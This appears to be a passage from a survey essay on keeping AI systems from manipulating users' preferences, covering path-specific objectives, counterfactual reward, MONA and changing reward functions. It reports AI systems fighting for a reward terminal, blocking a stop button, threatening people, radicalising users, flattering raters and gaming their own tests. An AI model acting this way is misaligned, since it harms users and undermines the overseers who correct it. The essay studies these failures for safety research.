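Suppose a system has to choose a two-year magazine subscription for a child who loves comics. If it treats her present tastes as frozen, it orders comics. If it assumes her tastes will drift as they usually do at her age, and most children her age lose interest in comics within months, it orders something else. With a policy baseline, it simulates how her tastes would change under its own default behaviour. If the default is to show her a bit of everything, and the simulation predicts that she would then take up astronomy, the system scores each magazine as if she liked astronomy.

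Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rough substitutes. The mathematics does not determine which default is fair to the child, which is a moral question. Each baseline works only if the preferences held fixed do not depend on the act, even indirectly. If the designers used the tastes the child reported next month, the system could gain by changing her tastes this month. If they used the tastes that the system's own behaviour would produce, they would be computing the ordinary score again.

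### Ignoring one channel

Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* had already proposed a similar score in 2016, but with the agent's own behaviour as the baseline. Let B be the variable whose influence the agent should ignore, C the outcome, d the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts, and d′ an alternative to d. The score of the alternative is

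v_d(d′) = E[U(C)]

where A comes from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)), and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)). The agent compares its options with B distributed as its present behaviour would make it, and d is acceptable if no alternative scores higher.

This definition is circular, since changing d also changes B. In Taylor's example, B is whether somebody presses a shutdown button:

| Act | Utility if the button is pressed | Utility if not | Actual state of the button |
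|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 10 | 0 | Not pressed |
| Press the button, then shut down | 5 | 0 | Pressed |
| Make 10 paperclips | 0 | 10 | Pressed |
| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | 0 | 9 | Not pressed |

If the agent is going to make 10 paperclips, someone will press the button, and with the button pressed the agent would do better to shut down. If it is going to shut down, nobody will press the button, and it would do better to make paperclips. The only solution is to make paperclips half the time and shut down the other half. Both acts then score 5, though either one actually gives a utility of 0. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity by using a default that doesn't depend on what the agent is learning to do.

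Taylor's formula also makes the agent ignore warnings, as causal indifference does. According to a comment on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, this happens because the formula draws B afresh, without regard to anything the agent has seen that predicts B. A path-specific agent would use the warnings, because its score keeps the same background numbers when it supposes the baseline act. But this also makes its score harder to estimate than Taylor's, which requires only the results of interventions.

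### Scoring by the answer she would have given

Counterfactual reward applies to agents that learn their goal from people and might influence what they learn. Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a policy baseline in which the reward function itself is the delicate part.

Suppose a household robot earns 1 for serving coffee to someone who asked for coffee, 0.7 for serving tea to someone who asked for tea, and 0 otherwise. If it asks a neutral question, its owner is equally likely to ask for either, so it averages 0.85. If it asks "You'd like coffee, wouldn't you?", she always says yes, and it earns 1. Under counterfactual reward, the designers score the drink by what she would have said to the neutral question. The leading question doesn't reveal that answer, so the best the robot can do after asking it is serve coffee and average 0.5. It does better to ask the neutral question and serve what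 she asks for, which still averages 0.85.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) builds the supposition into the agent's planning. The agent learns as accurate a model of the world as it can, makes an altered copy, finds the best act in the copy and does that act in the real world. In one design, people can send the agent a new reward function through a terminal. An ordinary agent that gets a reward of 10 for making paperclips would do better to type in a reward function that gives it 10 to the power 10,000 instead. It would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the altered copy, the present reward function scores every later step, whatever anyone types. The agent would therefore gain nothing by typing in a new one, and would lose the reward of 10 it could have got for making paperclips. This is close to the fixed-state method, with the reward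 function held fixed.

Holtman's method partly answers Soares's complaint about systems that act on false beliefs, since the agent's learned model remains accurate and only the copy used for planning is wrong. But planning with that copy may still give the agent other reasons to interfere. In a related design, the agent plans in a world where its stop button has no effect on it. Holtman points out that it might still plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and if its model of human psychology is accurate, threats will work better once people can't reach the button, which gives the agent a reason to block it.

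### Why experiments can't settle the score

For a single time step, experiments are often enough to calculate a path-specific score. You can show some users the plain post and record their opinions, then measure how users with each opinion respond to the angry post. If z runs over the possible opinions, the score is

Σ P(Z=z | do(ā)) × E[U | do(a), do(Z=z)]

This assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both opinions and clicks. A harder problem arises over several steps, because the post also affects things that the score is supposed to count, and some of those then affect opinions.

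Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, work out when experiments can measure an effect through some causal paths but not others. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if each patient took the painkillers she would have taken without it. Experiments can answer this because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. They can't answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia affects survival both directly, which we want to count, and through antibiotics, which we want to exclude. We would have to treat each patient as having the pneumonia she would have with AZT when we work out the direct effect, and the pneumonia she would have without AZT when we work out her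 antibiotics.

Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it tells one story along one path and a different story along another. A variable is a recanting witness if an allowed path leads to it from the act, and both an allowed path and an excluded path lead from it to the outcome. If there is one, no set of experiments can identify the path-specific effect. If there is none, experiments are enough, as long as the variables in the graph have no unmeasured common causes. (Farquhar and colleagues print the condition the wrong way round, though their example of a problematic variable fits the original.)

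In the recommender, the witness might be whether the user stays on the app all evening. Suppose staying makes her interested in politics and also gives her the habit of opening the app, and that she clicks tomorrow if she has either the interest or the habit. Her interest is the preference whose influence we want to exclude. Here are two models of how users respond to the posts, with numbers from the proof by Avin and colleagues:

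| Share of users | Model 1: plain post | Model 1: angry post | Model 2: plain post | Model 2: angry post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Leaves | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| One third | Stays | Leaves | Stays | Leaves |
| One third | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

In both models, two thirds of users stay after the plain post and one third stay after the angry one, so every experiment gives the same results in both. The models give different scores if we score the angry post using the interest each user would have had after the plain post. In model 1, every user has either the habit from the angry post or the interest from the plain post, so everyone clicks and the score is 1. In model 2, one third of users have neither, so the score is 2/3.

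The difference can change what the agent should do. Suppose the angry post costs the system 0.1 in lost advertising. It then scores 0.90 in model 1 and 0.57 in model 2, while the plain post scores 0.67 in both. A path-specific agent should show the angry post if model 1 is right and the plain post if model 2 is right, but it cannot learn from any trial which model is right.

### What would give an answer

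Given the experimental results, the angry post's score could be anywhere between these two scores, from 0.57 to 0.90. To narrow the range, you have to assume something about how the same person would respond to each post. If nobody who would leave after the plain post would stay after the angry one, model 2 is right. If a user's response to one post is independent of her response to the other, 2/9 of users have neither the interest nor the habit. The angry post then scores 7/9 − 0.1, or about 0.68, which is slightly higher than the plain post's score.

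*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calculates such bounds for processes with many steps by assuming limits on how outcomes may differ between acts. Bounds can be enough to choose an act, but not if the alternative's score lies between them, as the plain post's does here.

Avin and colleagues note that the problem can disappear in linear models, where effects add up. If the habit and the interest each added half a click, the angry post would score 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.5 in both models before its penalty, because only the averages would matter.

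In a simulation, you can run the same user twice with the same random numbers, once with each post, and see the score each time. This method, which Farquhar and colleagues rely on, gives an exact answer about the simulated user. But you could build one simulator from model 1 and another from model 2, and both would fit every experiment on real users yet lead to opposite recommendations.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that doesn't compare what the same person would do in two different worlds, so future randomised trials could test its claims. It replaces the two imaginary copies of the decision with real, separate treatments. For example, you could test a post with the angry post's headline and the plain post's text, if the headline affected only clicks and the text affected only opinions. The theory agrees closely with the nested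 version unless there is a recanting witness. Splitting the post wouldn't remove that problem, because one user still couldn't both stay on the app and leave it.

### Pushing somebody into a river

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two small simulations. In the simpler one, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can barge the person into a river to take that path. The reward function depends only on the ice cream, and the person's position is the delicate part of the world.

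The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Barging therefore seems useless, and it goes the long way. To check the result, the researchers also calculated each agent's score with an 11-point penalty for barging, which neither agent had seen:

| Agent | Reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random act at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

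The last agent sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. When that happens, it sees that the short path is clear and takes it. It won't use the person as a means to an end, but it will take advantage of an accident, even one it caused.

The other simulation, which David Krueger and two colleagues designed earlier, has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks recommend articles and earn a point for each click. Users who click become more active on the platform, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. This selection favours networks that make their users more predictable, even though each network trains only on its immediate results.

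Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for selection, treating users' preferences, but not their loyalty to the platform, as delicate. They tried all three ways of setting the preferences, using what users would want after seeing random articles, what they would want if their preference for their favourite topic slowly grew stronger, and what they wanted at the start. Averaged over 100 runs, each method slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

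The drift didn't stop, however. Even networks that recommended articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation always come to like what they see. Accurate networks caused more because they kept showing people the same topics. These early demonstrations used toy worlds whose causal graphs the researchers knew. They show that the method can remove an incentive, but provide little evidence about how much real users' preferences would change.

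### Influence without an incentive

Suppose the user clicks on the angry post today with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. If we hold her opinions at what they would be after the plain post, the angry post now scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 and the plain post still scores 1.2. The path-specific system therefore shows the angry post, and her opinions harden just as much as before, even though the system gets no credit for hardening them.

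*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes control incentives from impact incentives, which also cover influence that is only a side effect. Removing a control incentive makes people safe only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable preference to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut even if you use it as a mallet. Political beliefs may be somewhat stable, since people already live among many competing influences. But they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be content that would radicalise her, as in the angry post example. They know of no general way to prove that a preference is stable.

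Side effects can also be systematic. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman discuss a computer game in which an AI system chooses a player's opponents and earns money when she buys items. An opponent can affect her purchases by changing which items she likes or by teaching her more about the game. If her tastes and her understanding of the game are independent, holding her tastes fixed works as intended. But if players who understand the game better also come to want better swords, a system that profits from teaching her will steadily change what she wants.

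The method can also remove influence that people would welcome. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses path-specific objectives to train an agent in a war game without credit for influencing the other player's decision. The agent learns to be honest, but it can't learn to influence the other player for the better. By the same reasoning, a medical assistant trained this way would get no credit for persuading a patient to take a drug she needs.

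### Leaving out the future instead

A later method removes more of the agent's incentives and needs no counterfactual model of the user. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent using only the reward for its present step and an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. They prove that the agent has a control incentive over its present situation, reward and approval, but none over any later situation or reward. A recommender trained this way would gain nothing from tomorrow's clicks, so it would have no reason to harden users' opinions today unless the overseer approved.

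In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. With MONA, it got lower scores during training but wrote much better programs, as judged by tests it hadn't written. However, an agent trained with MONA can't learn a brilliant long-term strategy if its overseer doesn't recognize the strategy's value. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think the risks are still limited. They also warn that it removes only the incentive that training gives for harmful long-term strategies, and an agent might pursue one for other reasons.

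The theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, which it could do by learning to make a bad step look promising. The overseer must also base approval on a forecast, not on observed results. Farquhar and colleagues found that harmful long-term strategies can return when approval depends on results, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up their open question of how much dependence is safe. If approval depends entirely on results, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. If the overseer waited to see tomorrow's clicks before approving today's post, the recommender would again gain by hardening the user's opinions.

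## Which version of a person's preferences should count?

An agent that gains nothing by changing a person's preferences still has to choose which preferences to serve when that person changes their mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her get healthier by refusing any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it goes against one of her instructions.

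The assistant could serve the preferences a person had at the start, those she has now, those she will have afterwards, those she would have had without the assistant, or those she would have after ideal reflection. Someone weighing up her own future selves faces a similar choice, but an assistant that can influence her may also be able to steer her towards the preferences that are easiest to satisfy.

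### One person, several sets of scores

The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of acts, the probabilities of each act's outcomes, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace this reward function with a family of them, written R_θ. θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she would score an act. The agent's acts can change θ as well as the situation. So θ is a preference variable, and the designer has to choose which R_θ to use as the scoring utility at each step.

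In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. His scores are:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Each Bob also has an opinion about how the system should treat the other. Bob in his natural state wouldn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he had come to believe in them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no decision rule is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

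Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. Here are the totals under four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare:

| Whose scores count | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob at each moment | 100 | 30 |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | 30 |

### What she wanted at the start

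Serving Alice's original preferences lets her bind herself, as Ulysses did when he told his sailors to tie him to the mast. It also seems to remove any reason to change her preferences, since the new ones wouldn't count.

Changing a person's preferences can be the best way to get them what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. By his original standards, this raises his daily score from −1 to 0. The frightened Charlie, anxious and still short of his target, scores the same day at −5.

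The rule can also trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he stops believing. Asking him again every year may not help, because the converted Bob will ask to stay that way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar criticism of assistants that aim at the preferences they currently infer, since users and societies change.

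### What she wants at each moment

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he became one, he would hate it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though every step would score −10 by his preferences as a poet. An assistant that scores each step by what he wants at the time would leave him alone, which seems right.

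A system following the same rule converts Bob. He objects once, scoring that step at −100, and then approves of everything that follows. Even if the converted Bob scored each later step at only 11, compared with 10 if he were left unconverted, a system that planned at least 112 steps ahead would get a higher total by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. If the converted person's long-run average score is higher than any the system could get without converting her, a system that plans far enough ahead will convert her. They think recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to following this rule.

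Adding up the scores can show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if both Bobs use the same scale. If the natural Bob could protect himself by raising his objection from −100 to −1,000, the converted Bob could raise his enthusiasm to match.

A system that looks only one step ahead wouldn't convert Bob, because it would compare −100 with 10. But it would show people clickbait, which gets a click now but makes them distrust its recommendations later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

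### What she will want afterwards

People often judge an experience more accurately after they have had it. A user who looks back on a week of clickbait may wish she had read the news, and an assistant that acted on that later preference would have shown her the news.

But the system could also influence her final opinion. In Carroll and colleagues' story, Alice's assistant learns that calming her worries about her health makes her more satisfied in the end than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She keeps eating badly and is truly content. With Bob, this rule favours conversion even if the system acts only once, because the converted Bob gives that act a score of 100. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, since people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

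An assistant could also make someone content by narrowing her options. Suppose it finds theatre tickets hard to book and keeps telling a client that there are none. After a year, she says she never much liked the theatre. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences like hers adaptive. He thought they are a poor guide to what is good for people because they come from a lack of options. As a test, he suggested that if someone is free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her wish to do it. To apply this test to the client, we would have to offer her tickets and see whether she still stays at home.

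Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball has also adapted to what she can do, but it would be insulting to discount her enthusiasm. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own appraisal of them separates the good from the bad. That test works for the basketball player, but less well for the theatregoer if her appraisal has adapted too.

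### What she would have wanted without the agent

This rule protects Bob, who would have stayed as he was without the system. It also allows for ordinary change, such as a child growing out of comics. But it doesn't protect Derek, who would go on wanting to be a poet if left to himself, so an assistant that scores his life by that wish pushes him into poetry. The rule also gives no credit for improving on what would have happened anyway, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

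Harms used the same baseline as a target instead of a judge. His formula for a well-behaved system multiplies the power it gives people by a measure of how little it changes their values:

score = empowerment × similarity(values with the system, values if it did nothing)

The similarity runs from 0 to 1. One formula he suggests for it is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose Carla has a 10% chance of coming to care more about animals than about eating meat if the system does nothing, and a talk about the history of philosophy would raise that chance to 50%. The similarity is then √(0.1/0.5 × 0.9/0.5) = 0.6, so the system would avoid the talk unless it increased Carla's power by more than two thirds.

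Harms admitted that this was a bad result, noting that the penalty discourages harmless acts such as talking about the history of philosophy. He also accepted that the penalty stops a system from defending people against other manipulators. If a dishonest campaigner would have raised Carla's 10% to 50%, a system that blocks him keeps her at 10%, but the similarity falls to about 0.69 because she no longer matches the 50% baseline. The system also couldn't let her use its tools to protect herself, and in an extreme case it might manipulate her on the campaigner's behalf.

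He partly fixes the problem by imagining the system doing nothing for only a moment, in which Carla's values would hardly change. The system could then build her a refuge from propaganda if she asked for one. But the philosophy talk would still count against the system to the extent that the talk changed her values.

Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding any departure from the baseline, but in most of their examples this would require the system to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a looser rule, which limits both the total change in a person's preferences relative to a baseline and the change in any one step. This rule can allow the philosophy talk, but it can also allow a dishonest message that changes Carla's preferences just as much.

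### What she would want after ideal reflection

In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for you is what you would want your actual self to want if you had full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so a good assistant would bring him water.

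Treating the informed self as an adviser avoids the objection that his own tastes may not suit the actual person. Suppose a labourer's informed self has learned advanced mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self need not want the actual labourer, who would be baffled by theorems, to spend his evenings proving them.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel (not the decision theorist Howard Sobel) questions whether one adviser could know what every possible life is like. Part of being a certain kind of Amish person, for example, is not knowing what other lives are on offer. An adviser who has experienced those other lives no longer has that ignorance. She could forget each life before trying the next, but then she couldn't compare them all. Connie Rosati (1995) argues that so much information might turn you into a very different person, and asks why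 that person's opinions should have any authority over you.

These objections seem strongest when the choice is between whole lives. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration, not how it feels to be Amish. But the hard cases for an assistant, like Derek's, are often about how to live. Carroll and colleagues add the practical problem that nobody knows how to put a real person into the ideal state and ask her what she prefers.

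### Getting every self to agree

A cautious designer could require every version of the person to agree. Carroll and colleagues call a decision rule unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such rules, they look for one where no other rule would be better for some selves and worse for none.

With Bob, this rightly requires the system to do nothing, because his natural self scores anything else lower. In another case, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone, but the two cases have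 the same numbers. Any general rule that uses only the numbers will therefore get one of them wrong.

A designer could choose one privileged self for each case, Bob's natural self and Diana's energised self, but that choice is a moral judgement that the model can't supply. Perhaps that judgement rests on the value of health and true belief. Bykvist notes that this only partly solves the problem. Suppose a good life combines objective worth with the person's own endorsement, and preferences decide between lives when worth does not. In those cases the standard is again unstable, because it depends on which life the person leads.

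Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. The examples are tiny and use hand-picked numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it often would. Diana's case is the most troubling, because better measurement of her preferences wouldn't help. Once designers have chosen an objective, they can always turn the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward function by including the whole history in the description of the situation. Because this works for any objective, it gives no reason to choose one over another.

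### Counsel and manipulation

Diana's trainer might be an example of good counsel, and Bob's conspiracy theories an example of manipulation. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, looks for an exact definition of the difference that an AI system could use, and suspects that none exists.

Byrnes begins with how people ordinarily think about manipulation. Suppose somebody lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We trace the press back to the liar and say that the liar manipulated Ahmed. If we had traced it back only to Ahmed's own wishes, we would have called it his free choice. According to Byrnes, this treats a person's deepest wishes as having no causes of their own, which is false. Ahmed's wishes come from his biology, his upbringing and what other people have told him. The better you can predict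 how each remark will change what he wants, the less sense it makes to ask whether the resulting wish is his own. Byrnes expects very capable AI systems to make such predictions well.

He adds that the words also express approval. People who are good at changing others' wishes call it inspiration or leadership, or use favorable phrases like the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI system with some other goal and a rule against manipulation might gradually change people's norms to suit its goal, while classifying this as helpful counsel.

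The part about free will seems weaker than the rest. One commenter points out that we can describe the lie to Ahmed without mentioning free will, by saying that the liar gave him a false belief that predictably led him to act for the liar's ends. We can also keep a concept after finding that our theory about it is mistaken, as Byrnes accepts for many everyday ideas about physics. Byrnes replies that he discussed free will to raise the possibility that no exact definition exists, and that his main argument is his survey of the alternatives.

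He thinks ideal reflection is worth considering as a baseline, where counsel moves a person towards what she would conclude after such reflection and manipulation moves her away from it. But he wonders whether she would go mad if she reflected for an infinite time, and whether most people would end up with true beliefs. He also considers a system that is indifferent to what people end up wanting. He likes how well this fits ordinary intuitions, but doubts that such a system could explain a surprising discovery, since a good teacher has to care whether the pupil understands, and understanding something new often changes what people want.

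Byrnes also objected to Harms's baseline, arguing that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that his penalty covers what people value for its own sake and not their plans. A system could tell him that a shop is closed, which would only change his plan to go there. It shouldn't tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much he cares about pigs, unless it has to counteract some other pressure on his values. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the objection, but said he still didn't know how to give the kind of AI he studies such an abstract goal.

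Harms's distinction works well for the shop but is harder to apply to the pigs. If the listener has always cared about suffering and didn't know that pigs suffer, the story corrects a belief and so changes what he plans to eat. If he knew and didn't care, it changes a value. To tell which, the system needs to separate his values from his beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from his behaviour without further assumptions.

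Another commenter describes a proposal and attributes it to the theory team at the Alignment Research Center. Roughly, the system would take an action only if the person's possible future selves approved of it on the whole, including the selves that would result from the other actions it could have taken. If an advertisement would make everyone who saw it want a world full of paperclips, the selves who never saw it could outvote the one who did. But the result depends on how much weight each possible action gets. Suppose a single experience would make you care one unit more about cats, and no available experience would do the opposite. If having it and never having it get equal weight, you might end up half a unit fonder of cats, and different weights would change that amount.

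### Is an inexact line good enough?

Most people can tell a doctor's advice from a con trick without a definition, and Carroll and colleagues observe that we generally help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Several of Byrnes's commenters think an AI system could do the same by avoiding whatever its user would count as manipulation and asking her about borderline cases. One of them imagines a system that tells its user it likes pink ponies and plans to keep presenting the future in ways that make ponies look good. The user can then allow or forbid this.

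However, the system could influence her answer, or lead her never to ask. By the end of a skilful conversation, she might approve of methods that she would have called severe manipulation at the start. Byrnes similarly points out that a brainwashed person is glad, in hindsight, of the brainwashing. Her judgement should therefore come before the influence. Even that judgement isn't perfect, because some people who freely agree to therapy later decide that the therapist manipulated them.

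Another suggestion answers part of Byrnes's worry about teaching. The system could try to make sure people fully understand the evidence and arguments, without trying to change their conclusions. If someone understood an argument and still rejected it, the system would stop there. It would still have some influence through its choice of what to explain.

These make a good case for an inexact line, at least for systems whose conversations people can inspect and whose mistakes they can correct. The case is weaker for the systems that worry Byrnes, which would be capable enough to find what the line doesn't cover. In Diana's case, the trainer could ask her in advance, when she is neither exhausted nor fresh from a run, whether she wants nudges on days when she would refuse them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such a preference, because its reward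 functions score acts and situations but not the change from one reward function to another.
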